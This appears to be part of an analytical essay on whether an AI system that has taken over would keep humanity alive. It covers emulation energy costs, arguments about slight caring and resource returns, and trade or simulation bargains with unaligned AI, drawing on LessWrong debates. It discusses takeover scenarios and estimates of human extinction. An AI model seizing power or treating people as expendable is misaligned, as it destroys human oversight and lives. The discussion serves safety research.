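Running an emulation for one year at normal speed takes 4.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, about as much as scanning the brain. A successor short of power could run the emulation more slowly to spread this energy use over a longer period. At a tenth of normal speed, the person would notice the slowdown only if they looked at a clock outside the emulation. *The Age of Em* estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

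AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that slowing an emulation down saves little power once memory uses most of it. Suppose holding the data takes 1 percent of the 14 megawatts. At half speed, the emulation draws 7.1 megawatts. At a hundredth of normal speed it draws 280 kilowatts, half of it for memory, and at a thousandth it draws 154 kilowatts. It would also occupy nearly as many chips as a fast one.

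Running people in turns avoids that problem. If only 80 million people run at a time, each for one year in a hundred, the successor needs a hundredth of the chips and 1.1 petawatts of power. Everyone could then live on Earth within the 1.2-petawatt heat limit. The other 7.9 billion would wait in storage, which takes fewer resources. Reading one person back from a set of 30-terabyte hard drives would take about 33 hours if each drive delivered 250 megabytes per second, which is short compared with a year-long turn. Families and friends might never meet again unless they took their turns together.

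Neither method reduces the energy used per year of experience, except on adiabatic hardware, where running ten times slower might use a tenth of the energy per operation and so a hundredth of the power. A successor with such hardware and a lot of time could give people the same number of years of experience for far less energy.

An emulation that stops running becomes part of the dormant archive, and the power it then needs depends on how its data is stored. *To Store or To Regenerate?* gives 0.23 watts per terabyte for idle hard drives, so an emulation's 1.6 petabytes on spinning disks would draw about 370 watts, almost four times as much as a living body. Glass plates need no power once written, and those for one emulation would weigh about 20 kilograms. Writing them takes as much energy as running the emulation for nine seconds, but a thousand laser beams would need six days.

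Unlike the original scan, a paused emulation includes everything the person has experienced since the scan was made. A successor could therefore pause everyone when power ran short and resume them years later without losing their recent memories.

### Copying

A computer can copy an emulation without another birth or brain scan. Hanson expects this to drive wages down. If an emulation earns more than its computer costs, someone can profit by putting another copy to work. More copies compete for the same jobs until each earns barely enough to keep running. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, emulations that can no longer earn that much could be erased, move to an archive, or live off savings at a very slow speed.

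Hanson assumes an economy in which emulations do most of the work. A successor far more capable than humans would have little reason to hire emulations, so copying them would be less profitable. People might still want copies of themselves, to do several things at once or as a substitute for children, and biology would not limit how fast they could make them.

Hanson thinks an economy of emulations might double every month. If the number of emulations grew that fast, starting from 8 billion at 14 megawatts each, they would need the Sun's entire output in under three years. Better hardware that ran each emulation on 100 watts, 140,000 times less power, would postpone this by only 17 doublings, or less than a year and a half.

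The successor could limit the number of running copies, as it could limit births in a habitat. It might allow people unlimited stored copies, since copies on glass need no power, but require them to pause one copy before starting another. Or it could give each person a fixed amount of power to divide among their copies. Someone with 14 megawatts could run one detailed copy at normal speed or, if each copy's memory took 1 percent of full power, about nine copies at a tenth of normal speed.

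## Whether a tiny cost is a reason to pay it

For a successor that controls a whole star, most ways of keeping 8 billion people alive would take less than a billionth of its power. Some writers conclude that it would probably keep them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Keeping people would take a minute share of a successor's resources.
2. A successor would probably care about people slightly, or others who care would repay it for keeping them.
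3. A slight motive is enough to pay a minute share.

The first premise is mostly arithmetic, and it holds for a successor that is patient and has no rivals. The other two premises are about motives, and people who accept the first still disagree about them.

### Costs and probabilities

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt ranks three options by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth would take the most, followed by keeping bodies alive in shelters, then keeping people only as uploads (his word for emulations of scanned brains). He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the successor's resources, and uploads perhaps a trillionth.

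Ranking the options by power alone would reverse part of this order, because with present chips 8 billion detailed emulations would draw about 2,000 times as much power as the low-energy habitats. But if the successor can reach billions of galaxies, both amounts are negligible compared with the initial delay from moving people into shelters or scanning them before its industry kills them. In a comment, Greenblatt calls the delays for sheltering and scanning comparable, so uploads may save much less than his figures suggest. He adds that giving humanity a whole star a few decades later would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the successor's resources. A successor whose motive to help is too weak to make it delay its first factories by a month could therefore still give any survivors a star.

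Greenblatt also estimates how many people would die if AI systems took over against their developers' intentions. He thinks it 85 percent likely that such systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, from their own values or from trade. He gives 20 percent to circumstances in which a small motive wouldn't be enough, such as impatience, an industrial race, or a successor that never gets round to acting on so minor a concern. That leaves

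0.85 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.7

or about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the successor's resources. Overall, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people at about 25 percent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 percent. After he includes deaths during the takeover itself and AI systems that actively want people dead, the chance of extinction rises to 25 percent. On average, about half of all people die.

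Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In a comment, he put the chance that AI systems would themselves care enough about people to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them at about 35 percent. He raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, to roughly 35 percent. He had more hope in trade than in kindness, and gave trade a 75 percent chance of making it worthwhile to keep people alive, provided that AI systems care about such trades and nobody offers more for another outcome. These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes".

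Christiano relies more on kindness. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* collects forum comments in which he argues that humans would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on respecting the wishes of weak creatures. He finds it odd to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less. A millionth of a millionth is a trillionth, and a trillionth of the world economy is about $120 a year. According to a comment under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of an essay by Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Carl Shulman agrees with Christiano almost entirely. Shulman also stresses practical motives, such as the value of humans for trade and science, and uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react to their deaths. Neither of them finds this reassuring, and Christiano still thinks there is about a 50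 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions.

### A low cost is not a motive

You could keep a pile of 41 stones in your house at almost no expense, but you almost certainly don't. Very few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill, either. Yudkowsky and Soares give both examples in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* and conclude that a successor would spend 800 gigawatts on human bodies only if it preferred that to every other use of the power.

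Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI makes the point with money. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. If he gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money after 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

Several commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* object to the comparison. Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77, so someone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that Arnault chose causes he liked, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that a stranger who expected a cheque would still have been wrong.

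In another commenter's version of the story, you owned a company that earned $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into one that earned $170 billion. You ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree. This version is closer to humanity's position, since people would be asking a successor that started with their resources to let them keep something they already had. But people expect Arnault to agree because he is human and shares ordinary ideas about fairness, and the commenter admits that a superintelligence might not share them.

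People might also try to support themselves through work. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* points out that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, so a weak creature can still have something to sell. Similarly, under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. To make 30 of each alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country can still have 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

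This result doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. If software could match a person's work at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, one H100 chip could do it on 700 watts. The person needs 6,000 watts even in the low-energy habitat, so their work would cover less than an eighth of the energy they need.

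Both sides agree that a successor with all the power and no motive to keep people would not spend resources on them. Greenblatt expects everyone to die in that case, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. In a discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a defender of the small-share argument likewise says the argument requires the successor to care about people at least a little.

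An indifferent successor might leave people alone if it wanted very little, but Yudkowsky doubts that this would last. If an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even a lazy AI might find that building an energetic one to work for it took the least effort.

### A share of resources or a fixed price

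Suppose someone values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that this person will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. A successor could likewise prefer a universe with people to one without them, other things being equal, and still use every kilogram of matter for something it liked better.

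Let *R* be the successor's resources and *h* the part it spends on people. If a unit spent on people is worth a hundredth as much to the successor as a unit spent on anything else, the total value is

(*R* − *h*) + 0.01*h*

The successor's returns are linear, meaning the billionth galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. Every unit it moves to people loses 99 percent of its value, so it gives them nothing, however large *R* is.

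Under diminishing returns, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. A standard example uses logarithms:

(1 − *a*) ln(*R* − *h*) + *a* ln *h*

The successor does best when one more unit would add the same value in either use, which means

(1 − *a*) / (*R* − *h*) = *a* / *h*, and so *h* = *aR*

The successor then devotes the fixed share *a* of its resources to people, whether it owns a planet or a galaxy. If *a* is a billionth and the successor has 20 billion galaxies, people get 20 of them.

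Greenblatt says he means something like this second kind of motive. By slight caring, he means a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources even after learning how much those resources could do. He calls the commenter's apple example a case of slight preference. The distinction is clear, but it moves the disagreement to premise 2, because he then has to show that AI systems would have the kind of caring that grows with wealth.

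Keeping everyone alive takes a minimum amount of power. Suppose a successor has only the sunlight reaching Earth and would give up at most 10¹³ watts to keep everyone alive. The low-energy habitats need 5 × 10¹³ watts, so the successor would refuse. The table shows how much the same successor would give up as it gained more power.

| Successor's total power | Most it would give up, linear returns | Most it would give up, logarithmic returns |
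|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 10¹³ W | 10¹³ W |
| The Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 10¹³ W | 2 × 10²² W |
| All the starlight in the reachable universe, 4 × 10⁴⁶ W | 10¹³ W | 2 × 10⁴² W |

If returns on resources are logarithmic, the successor can easily spare enough for the habitats once it has a star, and could leave Earth its sunlight as well. It refuses if returns are linear, however much it has. The size of the solar system therefore helps only when returns diminish. This answers Yudkowsky, who asks why size should matter if an AI already cares about people, since 800 gigawatts is a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

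If a successor values resources linearly, a larger universe can make human survival less likely, because a delay loses a fixed proportion of everything within reach. A month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, which contains at least ten billion stars. Such a successor would accept that delay only if it valued people more than those stars.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect at least some linear returns. Training might leave an AI with a hundred different desires, and even if most were easy to satisfy, a single desire that a little more energy would always help satisfy would be enough to make the AI want the whole Sun. This is a good argument that the successor would expand, but a weaker one that it would refuse to spare people, because keeping them could be another of its desires, strong enough to outweigh the small loss of energy.

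A critic of Greenblatt's calls it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to ignore absolute amounts as people often do. Greenblatt replies that preferences need not be entirely linear or concern only how matter ends up arranged. Even people who lean towards maximising total welfare, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A successor similarly reluctant to kill could spare people even if it valued each additional galaxy as much as the last, because that reluctance would limit what it was willing to do for more resources.

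Slight caring might also show up in short answers but not in long plans. The commenter with the peaches imagines a language model that chooses somewhat randomly, with better options more likely. Asked once whether to preserve Earth, it has some chance of agreeing, but it could abandon a long plan at any step. If it had a 10 percent chance of continuing at each of ten steps, it would finish the plan once in ten billion attempts on average. A more consistent successor could commit itself at the start, but single replies from present models are weak evidence about what it would choose.

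### Competition from other small causes

A successor with one slight concern might have many. If it set aside a millionth of its resources for all of them, it could support a thousand causes with a billionth each, or a million causes with a trillionth each. It would therefore be more likely to support keeping people if doing so used fewer resources.

In a comment under *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a future "GPT-100" explains that it can't spare Earth because humans are only one of its many predecessors, and every GPT-99 would want a planet too. If a million earlier systems each received as much sunlight as Earth does, they would take only 0.05 percent of the Sun's output. Giving each one a planet would be harder, because that would require matter as well as light.

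Saving animals as well could take more resources. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans. Saving them all would mean moving whole ecosystems or leaving Earth intact. Other slight motives might lead an AI to harm people directly. An AI that cared a little about Earth might remove people to make the planet more beautiful, or to fill it with rewarding tasks for a digital assistant. Greenblatt accepts that such motives are possible but says an AI could remake the planet and still house Earth's people elsewhere using few resources.

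Humans have some advantages over an arbitrary cause. They already exist, so the successor has to decide what happens to them, but it need never consider most things it could build. They would also have created the successor. One commenter compares Earth to a national park, since parks probably take up at least as large a share of the land as Earth does of the planets' total mass. Another replies that people put parks where the land is least productive. Earth would hold all of the successor's factories at the start, so it would be unproductive land only later.

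### How much one person displaces

A different objection starts from the enormous absolute value of matter. The comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that allows 8 tonnes per person also assumes that a computer could perform 10³⁵ operations per second for each kilogram of its mass. Turned into such a computer, the matter for one person's habitat would perform

8,000 kg × 10³⁵ operations/s per kg ≈ 10³⁹ operations per second

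One second of that person's life would displace as much computing as all of today's computers could do in three billion years. The commenter concludes that no misaligned successor would keep people in biological bodies.

The commenter calls 10³⁵ a plausible lower bound but doesn't derive it. Quantum physics allows much more in principle. The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how many distinct steps a system can take per second according to its energy *E*. If a computer could use the full energy equivalent of one kilogram, the limit would be

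2*E* / π*ħ* = 2 × (9 × 10¹⁶ J) / (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) ≈ 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. But no known design comes close to using matter in this way. The planet-sized computer that Bostrom uses in his estimates performs 10⁴² operations per second. At Jupiter's mass, this is 5 × 10¹⁴ per kilogram, or 200 billion billion times less than the commenter assumes.

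Heat is the more immediate obstacle. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's principle would require

10³⁵ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ watts

for every kilogram. To lose that much heat without getting hotter, each kilogram would need a radiator about the size of Poland. Turning the lightest habitats for 8 billion people into such computers would take about 50 times the Sun's output. The commenter's figure therefore requires almost perfectly reversible computing, which erases hardly any information.

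Power gives a more realistic measure of what a person displaces. The 6 kilowatts for someone in the low-energy habitat could erase at most 2 × 10²⁴ bits per second at room temperature, several hundred trillion times fewer than the operations in the commenter's figure. On the best conventional chips that Ho and colleagues consider likely, the same power would support about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to run two to six detailed emulations. A successor that valued emulations as much as living people would still give up something real by supporting a person, because it could run several emulations on the same power.

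The person's share of the successor's resources doesn't depend on the 10³⁵ at all. If the successor turned all the planets into computers of the same kind, they would perform 2.7 × 10⁶² operations per second, and one person would take up

8,000 kg / (2.7 × 10²⁷ kg) ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁴

of the total. A better or worse computer changes both sides equally. The 10³⁹ operations and the 3 × 10⁻²⁴ describe the same sacrifice, and whether it looks large depends on which kind of returns the successor has.

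Another commenter notes that the argument would also apply to human values, since people could use the matter in their own bodies to run far more minds. Someone else asks whether humans who controlled the future would kill aliens who wanted to stay on their planet, just to turn it into computers. The first commenter replies with a harder case, a planet of conscious beings whose settled wish is to build a machine that turns them all, children included, into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them by force. Respect for weaker beings therefore has limits even among humans, although the humans who intervened would presumably be trying to save the aliens.

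### Whether slight caring is likely

Christiano gives several reasons to expect AI systems to be at least slightly kind, meaning that they respect the wishes of whatever weak beings already exist. AI systems will probably have a messy collection of preferences, and the more they have, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Such a small concern would barely affect a system's performance in training, so there is little pressure to remove it. AI systems also learn from human writing and are rewarded for being helpful to people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that they might feel about humanity as humans would about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people would preserve if doing so were safe and took few resources.

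Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend it on having the fish grow into wiser creatures and learn about friendship. Like a parent, he would be helping them become what he wanted them to be. An AI could likewise change people into something they would not recognise as themselves. Preferences can also be satisfied in many ways, and if an AI granted people's wishes exactly as stated, only the most careful would survive.

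Christiano answers that people who want to help someone usually stop if that person objects strongly. An AI need not work out humanity's ideal future to understand that people don't want it to kill them. This seems right about whether people would stay alive. Soares's objection is stronger against the hope that they would live well and on their own terms. During the exchange, Soares also came to give more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive but change them.

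Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thinks kindness towards existing beings might not survive long reflection. People once tried to please gods in the sky, and most of their descendants stopped because they no longer believed in them, without feeling that they had become less caring. An AI might similarly come to regard "existing weak agents" as a confused category, and direct its kindness instead towards minds it could create. Greenblatt finds this implausible for humans. He expects that most would still want to preserve people who wished to live. Nobody knows whether AI values would change as Habryka describes.

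Competition could also remove a small concern for people, because if AI systems build new ones over many generations, those best at gaining resources will multiply. Greenblatt replies that a patient system could compete as hard as any other and act on its concern after winning. It would be at a disadvantage only if it had to spend resources on people while still competing, for example by building shelters before its rivals boiled the oceans. A month's delay could then lose it a large part of its future, and a slight concern for people would not be enough to make it accept that loss.

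Humans are the only example so far of a powerful species with weaker ones in its care. They pay to protect some animals and have driven others to extinction, often where protection was expensive or nobody organised it. They also confine billions of farm animals for their meat. A successor would have no similar use for humans, so it would lack that motive for mistreating them. The human record makes it plausible that another kind of mind would show a little kindness, but one example isn't enough to tell whether this is likely.

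### Payment from someone else

A successor that cared nothing for people might still keep them if it expected a reward. In the simplest case, a successor spreading through space might meet an alien civilisation willing to trade resources for living humans or the chance to study them.

Even a small chance of a sale could justify some expense. Suppose it would take the successor one extra day to preserve everyone's brain, which loses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the reachable universe. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a buyer who would pay a millionth of its resources, the expected gain would be

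10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

or twice the loss. With a one-in-a-billion chance, it would not be worth the delay.

Other proposals don't require the two sides to meet. In acausal trade, each party predicts how the other would behave and keeps its side of a bargain because it expects the other to do the same. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces a related idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. People who succeeded in controlling their own AI could simulate other AIs that believed they had taken over, and reward those that spared humanity. An AI that had really taken over couldn't rule out being one of these simulations, so it might spare people just in case. If it put the chance of being simulated at one in a million, and the reward were worth a thousandth of everything it would otherwise own, its expected gain would be a billionth of that total. This would match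 Greenblatt's upper figure for sparing Earth.

*Message to Any Future AI* addresses arguments of this kind directly to the successor. It is meant for publication on the internet, where any future AI might read it, and it aims to persuade even an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips to spend a very small part of its resources on people.

Soares objects that a rescuer would have many other uses for its resources, and would not know which of countless possible AI systems it needed to pay, or what to pay it with. Buyers might also disagree, with one paying for a free human society with its own star and another for an untouched frozen copy. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should worship God in case he exists, which gives no clear guidance if several possible gods make conflicting demands. Greenblatt would be surprised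 if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death. But the successor would have to decide before it knew who the bidders were, and it would have reason to keep humans in the form that suited the most of them.

### The cheapest form that would do

Even a successor with a reason to preserve humanity might not keep people alive. It could choose whichever form of preservation satisfied its motive and used the fewest resources.

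| What the successor wants | Cheapest form that provides it | People now alive |
|---|---|---|
| The company or appearance of humans | Imitations, such as chatbots trained on people's writings | Die |
| The survival of the species | Genomes and cultural records | Die |
| Information about individuals, or something to sell later | Preserved brains or scans | Die, unless someone restores them |
| Continued human experience | Running emulations | Scanned, perhaps against their will |
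| Respect for people's own wishes | Living bodies, and Earth for those who want to stay | Live |

Imitations are a possibility because a copy that uses few resources can satisfy some desires. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares them to a plush toy given to a child who wants a pet. Greenblatt's kind of caring would rule out imitations, since replacing an animal with a toy doesn't respect the animal's wishes.

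The second form appears in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. An especially stingy successor could skip brain scans and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems acting as the first human society.

A seller would probably prefer an archive of brains because it keeps more options open than a genome. The successor could later rebuild people, or even their solar system, for most buyers, and would lose only those who insisted on the unbroken original. But such an archive might never produce a living person, and Greenblatt agrees with a commenter that uploads that are paused forever count as dead. He expects that a successor with any motive to run them would do so, because a few running emulations would use almost none of the resources of a civilisation that owned billions of stars.

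Whether running emulations would count as survival is harder to settle. Greenblatt counts an upload made without consent as a death only if the person would still object after thinking it over. A commenter thinks most people would feel differently with their current beliefs, and doubts that consent would mean much if a successor had arranged the choices. The successor might offer people death, life in a bare shelter, or an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most would choose the upload, but they would have had little say in the options. Another commenter expects many religious people to prefer an ordinary death to being copied and kept by aliens.

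The commenter suspects that a slightly kind AI would upload people anyway, reasoning that it knew what they would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt considers it more natural for such an AI to leave people's bodies alone if they regarded uploading as death, since doing so would take few extra resources. He also says that counting every upload without consent as a death would make little difference to his probabilities. But such an upload could still be death for the person involved, since every known way to scan a brain in enough detail destroys it.
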